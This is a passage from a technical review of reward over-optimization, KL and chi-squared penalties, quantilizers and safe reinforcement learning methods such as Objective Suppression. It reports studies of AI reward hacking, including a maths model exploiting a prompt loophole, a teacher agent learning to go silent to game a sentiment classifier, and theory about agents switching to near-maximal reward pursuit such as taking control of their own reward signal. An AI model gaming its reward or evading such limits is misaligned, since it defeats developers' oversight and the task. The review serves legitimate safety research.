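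These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and later work has found the same problem elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports severe over-optimization even under strict KL limits, including in methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey's explanation, which matches Wahi's point about small departures, is that a more flattering tone may raise the reward considerably while adding little to the divergence.

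In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on about 24,000 maths problems with a loophole in the prompts. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data, and reached zero after two. The training used a KL penalty throughout, but with β at only 0.001. By the formula above, one extra point of reward could then multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty this weak gives no protection, but it doesn't show what a strong one would do.

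Deng and colleagues got better results by restricting the direction of training. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they allowed changes only in those directions. The true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. This method is another kind of dampening, and it requires examples that developers know are free of the loophole.

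### An average limit and a limit on every action

A KL budget limits an average, so an agent can spend most of it on one rare action. Suppose the base policy takes some action once in a million decisions, and the agent has a budget of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the agent raises the action's probability to p and scales down everything else evenly, its divergence is:

p · ln( p / 0.000001 ) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p) / 0.999999 )

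The divergence reaches 2.3 when p is about 0.20, so the agent can take the one-in-a-million action in a fifth of its decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same divergence, but it caps the probability of each action, so it takes this action at most once in 100,000 decisions.

If the action does £1 million of damage, the expected damage per decision is £1 under the base policy, at most £10 under the quantilizer, and about £200,000 under the KL budget. Making the action rarer helps little because the formula depends on rarity only through a logarithm, so even a one-in-a-trillion action can rise to a probability of about 9%.

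An agent will use its allowed KL divergence this way only if the rare action scores high enough. The KL limit therefore works better when extreme scores are either very rare or deserved.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how much depends on the size of rare errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can achieve an average reward as high as you like with a divergence as close to zero as you like. The construction is short:

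1. Choose a very high reward, t, that the base model almost never reaches.
2. Raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t. These answers each score more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the average.
3. Make t larger. The agent now needs such answers less often, and with a heavy tail their frequency under the base model does not fall fast enough to make them expensive.

For example, suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t², and the agent has to raise its average reward by about 10 points. With t = 1,000, it must raise a one-in-a-million chance to 1 in 100, which gives a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it must raise a one-in-a-trillion chance to 1 in 100,000, which gives a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats.

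Nearly all the model's answers are then the same as before. If the enormous rewards come from errors and the true value is light-tailed, the average true value ends up no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this loss of all the expected benefit "catastrophic Goodhart". The result is a disaster only if the rare high-scoring answers are themselves disastrous.

With light tails, extreme rewards are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence, so a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit.

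The same division appears when an agent selects answers with a reward above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. Under slightly stronger assumptions, raising the threshold improves the true value without limit if errors are light-tailed, but eventually brings no benefit if they are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer's cap still limits the harm at any fixed q, but it does not help the agent find better answers when the reward's ranking is useless.

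Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. Starling's rewards for the written texts roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens did too, but Starling's results for random tokens were ambiguous.

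Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence scored 2.24, while the chat model's answers averaged 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write that sequence that using it in 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that reward model, although a stronger search might find better exploits.

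Even with light tails, the reassuring theorem holds only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. A model often cheats instead of doing the task, so its error can be high when the true value is low. Deng's model lost all its true reward on maths problems, even though no answer could earn an enormous score.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this is a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, and a clipped reward gives the agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

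### Charging more for large departures

Another response keeps the penalty but changes the measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence is:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ½ · Σ π₀(a) · ( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )²

Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of new to old probability, where KL takes its logarithm, so it penalizes a single large increase much more heavily. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and an agent that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 20% both have a KL divergence of about 2.3, but their chi-squared divergences are 4.5 and about 20,000.

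*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that adds the KL and chi-squared divergences together. If rewards run from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 under the KL penalty and about 11 under the combined one. The combined penalty thus comes close to a quantilizer's cap on how much each action's probability can increase.

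They illustrate the difference with a case where the training data may miss important answers. The base model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One is worth 1, and the other, like all remaining answers, is worth 0. Because the two answers are so rare, the data may contain neither, and the reward model may then swap their values.

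Taking n = 100 and β = 0.1, their formulas give these results when the reward model has made that mistake:

| Policy | Decent answer | Overrated bad answer | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared penalty | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

The KL penalty leaves the model worse than it started. With the combined penalty, the model learns from the reward model's accurate estimate of the decent answer and is mostly unaffected by its unreliable estimate of an answer missing from its training data. A higher β would also protect the KL-penalized model here, but it would also learn less. Huang and colleagues prove that in examples like this, no setting of the KL penalty does as well as the combined penalty.

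Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that, for agents that act over many steps, two policies should be compared by the situations they reach, because small changes in action can lead to quite new situations. A driver who turns the wheel slightly further than usual for a few seconds leaves the road. Kosoy's quantilal policies limit visits to states for a similar reason.

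Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do.

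In RLHF and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood sugar regulation, penalizing a policy for reaching different situations than the starting policy gave a higher true reward in every environment than penalizing it for taking different actions. The chi-squared version of the penalty was usually less sensitive than the KL version to the choice of weight. Estimating the difference in situations requires training a separate network to tell the two policies' situations apart.

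### What an imitator cannot rule out

All these methods measure distance from a base policy, which for a language model is an imitation of human writing. A KL limit rules out anything the base policy never does, but a good imitator rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator of a human without staying close to the human. Suppose the human would never take some action, but the imitator, being unsure, gives it a 1% chance. The human's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human.

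Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour so far. Shorter programs get more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that explains the human behaviour, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Build a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs, and from then on pursues the agent's reward almost as well as possible. It is longer than the first only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good strategy.
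3. Since the event has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, and no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The second keeps its share of the imitator's belief.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator must therefore give some probability to near-perfect pursuit of the reward, even if no human would behave that way.
5. The agent waits for the event and switches to that behaviour. It pays for the switch once. After that, its actions are what the second program predicts, so they add almost nothing to the divergence.

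If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second program's share is about one in a million, and switching to it with certainty adds about 14 nats of KL divergence over the agent's whole life. A quantilizer choosing among whole lifetimes with q = 0.1 could raise that share to at most about 1 in 100,000. The quantilizer would therefore protect much better against the switch, but choosing among whole lifetimes is impractical.

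More training data barely helps, because the simplest event the imitator has not yet seen becomes more complicated only extremely slowly as the data grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions that were absent from their enormous training datasets.

The theorem is about reward. It matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward signal, and if the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, so real language models may behave differently.

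### A teacher that stops talking

To test the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

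A fixed KL penalty proved hard to tune. A low penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. The researchers instead built the agent so that its total KL divergence over an episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. If it left the teacher's line empty, the student's reply tended to be empty too, and the classifier rated that reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those Mixtral also predicted more silence. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for the agent to change the spacing or leave every line empty, but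 its behavior shifted in the same direction.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would silently ignore remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real teachers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

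Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget reduced the divergence per token. The share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. Developers who monitor only the divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behavior whose divergence occurred at the start of the conversation.

The experiment supports part of the theory. The agent found a simple, inhuman behaviour to which the imitator still gave some probability, and a modest budget was enough to make that behaviour permanent. The experiment did not show that highly rewarded behaviour is generally simple, and the only harm was that the agent acted as a rude teacher. It also included only three training runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

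### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator from Cohen's earlier work. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are three explanations and three possible actions:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Third explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
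| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 80%. It spends the remaining 20% asking a human what to do.

If the true description of the human is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the human, and it cannot take an action that the human would never take. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A sufficiently cautious setting keeps the true description in the set with high probability, provided that it was among the descriptions the imitator started with.

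The drawback is that the agent depends on human help, although the earlier work proves that its requests become rare over time. An agent kept this close to human behaviour may also miss strategies that no person would think of. The greatest obstacle is computation. The imitator has to weigh every program that might explain the human's behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable approximation. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same explanation.

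The remedy also keeps the limit on average KL divergence. If the human takes a harmful action once in a million decisions, an agent with a large enough KL budget can still make that action common.

### Selecting answers without further training

Best-of-N sampling avoids retraining the language model, but its limit on how much it can raise an answer's probability loosens as N grows. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a method whose limit doesn't depend on the number of samples. It draws N answers, keeps the fraction 1/M that the reward model scores highest, and returns one of those at random. With 1,000 samples and M = 10, it picks from the best 100. This is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and drawing more samples approximates the quantilizer more closely without loosening the limit.

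They judge a method by its win rate, the chance that its answer is better than a fresh one from the base model. Suppose the reward model ranks a fraction ε of ordinary pairs wrongly. No answer becomes more than M times as likely, so these errors can lower the true win rate by at most Mε. With plenty of samples, the guarantee is therefore about:

1 − 1/(2M) − M · ε

If the reward model is wrong about 1% of pairs, M = 7 guarantees a win rate of about 86%. At M = 50 the guarantee falls to 49%, slightly worse than not selecting at all. Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-N is close to optimal by this standard if developers choose N well. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever developers can tune N, since their own method needs a well-chosen M. Win rates don't measure how bad a losing answer is, so a high win rate does not rule out rare disasters.

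*From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes uncertainty in the reward without changing how answers are sampled. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's errors tend to be larger on unusual answers, so the method treats the error as a measure of uncertainty and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 samples per question. The small network trained only on answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

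| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward minus uncertainty | Uncertainty only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the deduction removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, the reward model had become unreliable, and ignoring it and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Similarly, in Carey's experiments, plain imitation beat maximizing an exploitable proxy.

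In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, apparently because it looked thorough. The answer also ignored the required format, and after the deduction it fell to 996th.

The deduction penalizes uncertainty, and the only dampening comes from best-of-N itself, which limits distance from the starting model very loosely at 512 samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* defends this choice by arguing that a limit on overall distance holds back every unusual answer, including the good ones, whereas a penalty on each answer lets a high enough score outweigh its unfamiliarity. But a wrong answer that looks familiar receives almost no penalty, and best-of-N is more likely to find one as the number of samples grows.

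## Suppressing the task reward near danger in safe reinforcement learning

A KL penalty restrains a language model in harmless answers as well as harmful ones. If an agent can predict danger, designers can instead weaken its pursuit of the task only near the danger. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who mostly work with simulated robots and cars, have developed several ways to do this, including Objective Suppression, the driving method of Zhou and colleagues.

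### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model in this field is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action, and receives a task reward r and a cost c. The cost might be 1 whenever a car hits something and 0 otherwise. The agent's problem is:

maximize the average of Σ γᵗ · rₜ, subject to the average of Σ γᵗ · cₜ ≤ d

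The sums run over the steps t of an episode, the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit on cost. A task can have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit.

The usual solution is to train the agent with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily costs are penalized. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, to a minimum of zero, while it is below. These adjustments lag behind the agent's behaviour. If a car has crashed for many rounds, λ is high by the time the car learns to drive safely, and stays high for many more rounds. The car then drives too cautiously, λ falls, and the crashes return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduce these swings by making λ respond to the current excess cost and its rate of change, as well as to the accumulated excess. Zhang,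 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report up to 74% fewer violations with a more elaborate controller.

A limit of zero causes a different problem, because the average cost can never fall below it and so λ can only rise. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that the result depends heavily on λ's starting value. The agent may stay unsafe if λ starts too low, or permanently overcautious if it starts too high.

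### Why an average limit tolerates rare dangers

Suppose a delivery car is allowed an average cost of 1 per trip, and a serious crash has a cost of 100. On one trip in 200, the car meets a cyclist at an unlit junction, and it crashes every time this happens. Nothing goes wrong on the other trips. The car's average cost is 0.5, so it satisfies the constraint. Training then lowers λ, which gives the car even less reason to slow down at the junction.

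In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this flaw "expectation myopia". *Saute RL* (2022) gives an example with a simulated car trained to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With a Lagrange multiplier, the average safety cost was 16.65, but the 90th percentile was 51 and the 99th was 64. Without a constraint, the figures were 19.88, 52 and 68, so the multiplier barely changed the worst cases. The paper's own method, which lets the agent observe how much of its safety budget remains, reduced the average to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero.

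Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter model, the uniformly constrained Markov decision process. It limits the predicted future cost of every action the agent might take in every state it reaches, including states it rarely reaches. The car at the unlit junction would violate this limit.

The limit on predicted violations is milder than a ban on risky states. In one example, two vehicles must get through a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than yielding because the other driver is unpredictable, so a ban would keep the car out. The limit lets the car explore the corridor and learn a safe way through.

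### Penalties, safety layers and Recovery RL

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a fixed penalty, chosen by hand, from the reward. Other methods let the agent pursue the task but override its dangerous actions. They rely on a safety critic, a network that predicts the future violations an action would lead to. When an action's predicted risk is too high, a safety layer replaces it with the closest acceptable one. Recovery RL instead switches to a second policy trained only to avoid violations.

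These methods work only if a safe fallback action exists and the agent can find it. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots a ready-made recovery controller, which took over whenever a robot left a region the designers considered safe. Three robots had 21, 43 and 255 times fewer falls during training than with PPO, with equal or better final reward. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7% of the recoveries ended in a fall.

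A recovery policy also has trouble when it must avoid two dangers at once. Zhou and colleagues used a version of Ant in which the robot had to avoid obstacles without collapsing. The recovery policy ignored the obstacles when they gave collapses a high weight, but with a low weight the robot tended to collapse in front of the obstacles.

### How Objective Suppression works

Zhou and colleagues start from a rule applied to each step after an episode ends. If the agent ran into danger after that step, training should make the step less risky; otherwise, training should make it better for the task. Switching abruptly between these aims makes training noisy, so they average over the episodes that might follow each action. This weights the task by the probability that no danger follows, and each risk by its own probability.

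These probabilities are hard to calculate, so the method approximates them from the safety critic's predictions. Write Q_R for the expected future task reward after an action, and Q₁ and Q₂ for the predicted future violations of two kinds. Training favours actions with a high value of:

exp( −κ · (Q₁ + Q₂) ) · Q_R − w₁ · Q₁² − w₂ · Q₂²

Here κ (kappa) sets the strength of the suppression, and w₁ and w₂ weight the two risks. The risks are squared because each prediction serves both as the quantity to reduce and as the estimate of its probability.

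Suppose an action has a task value of 100 and predicted risks of 0.1 and 0.2, and both penalty weights are 100. The penalties total 1 + 4 = 5. At κ = 1, the task value is multiplied by exp(−0.3), or 74%, and the total after penalties is about 69. At κ = 3, the multiplier is exp(−0.9), or 41%, and the total is about 36. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which is close to the multiplier at κ = 1 and well above the multiplier at κ = 3.

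The formula therefore both gates the task reward and penalizes danger. The gate makes a large task reward less attractive when an action is dangerous. The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid danger even when no task reward is at stake. If two actions have a task value of zero, the gate cannot separate them, but the penalty gives the safer one a higher score.

A gate can also backfire when task values are negative. Suppose a risky action and a safe action both have a task value of −100, for example because the agent loses points for every second it takes. The gate at κ = 3 raises the risky action's value to −41, and the penalty of 5 lowers it to −46, which is still higher than the safe action's −100. To prevent this, designers have to keep task values positive or set the penalties high enough.

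The gate's effect also depends on which reward it multiplies. *SCPO* multiplies the reward for each step. Suppose a car gains 10 points by running a red light and another 90 further along the road. A factor of 0 at the light removes the 10 points but leaves the 90 if the car gets across. Objective Suppression multiplies the whole predicted future reward, so it reduces both. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also examines how a multiplicative gate fails once the agent considers discounted future value. Some rewards for language models multiply scores in a similar way.

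### A separate price for every state

The gate can be factored out of the formula, which gives:

exp( −κ · (Q₁ + Q₂) ) · ( Q_R − λ₁ · Q₁ − λ₂ · Q₂ )

where λᵢ = wᵢ · Qᵢ / exp( −κ · (Q₁ + Q₂) )

The part in brackets has the same form as a task reward with Lagrange multipliers, but the multipliers depend on the state and the action. With κ = 3 and weights of 100, risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give multipliers of about 25 and 49. If both risks rise to 0.5, each multiplier rises to about 1,000. With no risk, both are zero. The car can therefore drive normally on an empty road and still face very heavy penalties at the unlit junction.

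Zhou and colleagues use this result to present Objective Suppression as a solution to their uniformly constrained problem, but the match is looser than that suggests. An ordinary multiplier keeps changing until the agent satisfies the constraint, whereas the multipliers here follow a fixed formula. The derivation also drops the permitted risk, assuming it is small, so designers cannot set a limit and expect training to enforce it. They have to choose κ and the weights, then see how much risk remains.

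Rare states are also still a problem for learning. The weight given to risk at the junction doesn't depend on how often the car goes there, but the amount of training data does. If the car seldom visits the junction, the safety critic has few examples of the danger, and if it predicts no risk, both the gate and the penalty disappear.

### Results in Ant and Safe Bench

Zhou and colleagues built Objective Suppression on top of Recovery RL, using the formula to train both the task policy and the recovery policy. They compared it with Recovery RL alone and with a fixed reward penalty. In Ant, the robot had to reach a target. These are the averages and standard deviations over five training runs:

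| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward penalty | 1,134 ± 321 | 69.70 ± 32.68 | 0.39 ± 0.10 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 ± 143 | 6.47 ± 1.88 | 0.42 ± 0.20 |
| With suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 ± 143 | 4.36 ± 0.75 | 0.43 ± 0.08 |
| With suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 ± 172 | 2.93 ± 0.67 | 0.54 ± 0.12 |

Safe Bench is a set of driving scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent controlled acceleration and steering, and earned reward for progress along a route. It had to avoid collisions, which ended the episode, and stay in its lane. These results come from three training runs:

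| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward penalty | 159 ± 16 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 63.0 ± 3.9 |
| Recovery RL | 125 ± 50 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 33.4 ± 19.8 |
| With suppression | 83 ± 23 | 0.078 ± 0.008 | 13.0 ± 8.8 |

In Ant, most of the improvement over the reward penalty came from Recovery RL, which had 91% fewer collisions. Adding suppression at κ = 3 removed a third of the remaining collisions and lowered the reward by only 5%.

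Suppression reduced task reward much more in Safe Bench. The agent earned a third less reward than Recovery RL and just over half as much as the reward penalty, although Zhou and colleagues describe the decrease as small. Since collisions ended the episode, an agent with fewer collisions should have had more time to make progress. The lower reward therefore suggests that the car drove more hesitantly.

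A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to crash. Collisions fell by about two thirds compared with Recovery RL, but collisions per 100 points of reward fell by only about half, from 0.19 to 0.09, which is still a substantial improvement.

The effect of κ in Ant is harder to explain. The robot had a third fewer collisions at κ = 1 than at κ = 3, and earned slightly less reward. Both should have been higher at κ = 1, because the task reward keeps more of its weight there. The difference in collisions is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

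One possible explanation is that the robot sometimes collapsed before it could walk into an obstacle, since collapses rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Another is that κ affects two policies and the data they learn from, so its overall effect may differ from its effect on a single action. Either way, designers cannot assume that raising κ makes the agent safer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that κ still needs tuning and further study.

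The small number of training runs adds to the uncertainty. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the margin of error across the eight easiest tasks was about 40% of the average score with three runs and 22% with five. In Safe Bench, the difference in collisions between suppression and Recovery RL is less than twice its standard error, and the difference in reward is about 1.3 times its standard error. The Ant table also gives the same standard deviation of reward, 143.40, for Recovery RL and for suppression at κ = 3, which may be a copying error.

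Zhou and colleagues say that suppression worked better in combination with other safety methods, but they give no results for suppression without Recovery RL, so readers cannot tell how well suppression works on its own. They also give no results for a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training, although they argue for state-dependent penalty weights on the grounds that a single weight is not enough.

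They tested a variant on private driving data covering thousands of real miles. Compared with Recovery RL alone, the car travelled further, harsh braking fell by 38%, and the collision rate fell by 2%, a far smaller reduction than in Safe Bench. They then used the method on a fleet of real vehicles and report that it performed as it had in simulation, but they give no figures.

### Lagrange multipliers in newer benchmarks

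*CRAX* provides the comparison with Lagrange multipliers that the driving study lacks, though it does not include Objective Suppression. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost stayed below 25. The last column shows how often each method earned the highest reward of all the safe methods, out of 24 tasks:

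| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Highest safe reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint (PPO) | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Penalty that rises after violations (P3O) | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| Switching between reward and cost (CRPO) | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

The fixed penalty worked well on the easy tasks but failed on most of the hard ones, so it is a weak baseline for judging Objective Suppression. The Lagrange multiplier was the safest method overall, but it usually gave up more reward than necessary. An older benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), also found Lagrangian methods the safest, while methods that override actions worked well only for simple robots.

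CRPO is similar to Objective Suppression but coarser. When the policy's average cost exceeds the limit, the next training step ignores the task reward in every state and only reduces cost. Because CRPO treats an empty road and a dangerous junction alike, its poor results on hard tasks are weak evidence against methods that suppress the reward according to the danger in each state. The benchmark also measures safety by average cost, so it cannot show whether any of these methods prevents rare disasters.

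The ranking by reward also depends on tuning. On one task, changing a single general training setting raised the reward of three methods, including the Lagrange multiplier, from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Costs varied less across settings.

### Zero limits and rare disasters

Wagner and colleagues tested methods with a cost limit of zero, which suits dangers that should never happen. They measured the share of episodes with no violation at all. They also measured a "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. In Point Goal, a simulated robot moves to targets among many hazards:

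| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |

TRPO is a relative of PPO that restricts how far each update can change the policy. CPO ignores the task reward whenever no small change to the policy would satisfy the safety limit. Under a safety limit of zero, CPO spent much of its training in this mode and learned to avoid hazards but not to do the task.

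SB-TRPO is less strict. In these tests, it required each update to achieve 75% of the largest available reduction in cost and used the remaining freedom to increase the reward. This produced a better balance between safety and reward, but nearly a third of its episodes still included a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use.

On the easier tasks, relaxing the limit to 15 made the older methods less safe without earning them much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more but became clearly less safe.

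*SteinGate* addresses rare disasters by checking the full distribution of costs across episodes. Designers specify an acceptable distribution, such as how many episodes should have no cost and how many may exceed the limit. If the observed distribution drifts too far from the specified one, training ignores the task reward until the costs look acceptable again. Chemingui and colleagues report fewer and less severe violations, with competitive reward. However, their test counts every episode above the limit the same, whether the excess is small or catastrophic.

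### Learning the prices and gating on risk

Objective Suppression calculates its Lagrange multipliers, the weights on safety violations, with a formula because learning a separate one for every state is difficult. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to output these multipliers and explain why earlier attempts were unstable. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raised it in safe places nearby. Once the agent learned to avoid the hazard, the network had fewer examples of it to train on, and its output there could stop reflecting the danger.

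The method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted. It also calculates a target multiplier for each state and trains the network to match it. In eight simulated tasks with five runs each, this gave a better balance of reward and safety than a single multiplier or an earlier multiplier network. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. When a robot moved faster, they rose in the area around an obstacle, because the robot needed more room to stop.

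Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, use predicted risk to decide how optimistic the agent should be. Five networks estimate the value of each action. With ρ as the predicted risk, the agent uses:

(1 − ρ) · highest estimate + ρ · lowest estimate

If the five networks' estimates run from 4 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.1 gets a value of 9.4, and one with a risk of 0.8 gets 5.2. If all five agree, the gate has no effect, even when the risk is high. The method therefore also subtracts a penalty for risk and excludes actions above a risk threshold. If every action is above the threshold, the agent takes the least risky one.

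In an easier version of Point Goal with a cost limit of 25, the results were:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 11.37 | 109.87 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 8.14 | 90.27 |
| Risk gating | 5.39 | 36.93 |

Gating reduced the cost by two thirds and the reward by half compared with PPO, but the agent still exceeded the cost limit by almost 50%. In a second task, its cost was more than four times the limit. Varying the penalty weight, much like varying κ in Ant, did not change cost or reward in a consistent direction.

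The Lagrange multiplier did far worse here than in *CRAX*, where it nearly always met a limit of the same size, so the training set-up strongly affects such comparisons. Two other Lagrangian methods also have identical rows in the results for both tasks, which suggests a mistake or a duplicated implementation.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method as an insulin controller for simulated patients with diabetes. Under the gated controller, adults spent more time in the healthy glucose range than under PPO (82.0% versus 77.3%), but also more time with dangerously low glucose (4.2% versus 2.2%). Adolescents did better on both measures, spending more time in range (71.6% versus 65.7%) and less time with low glucose (11.2% versus 13.8%).

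## Refusals and partial answers in language models

A driving agent that predicts danger can slow down, but chat models have traditionally dropped the task entirely. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a family of open language models, gives a typical example in which a user asks for a scam email requesting $10,000. Before safety training, the model wrote a plausible plea from a robbed traveller. Afterwards, it refused, explained that scams are unethical and possibly illegal, and offered to help with something else.

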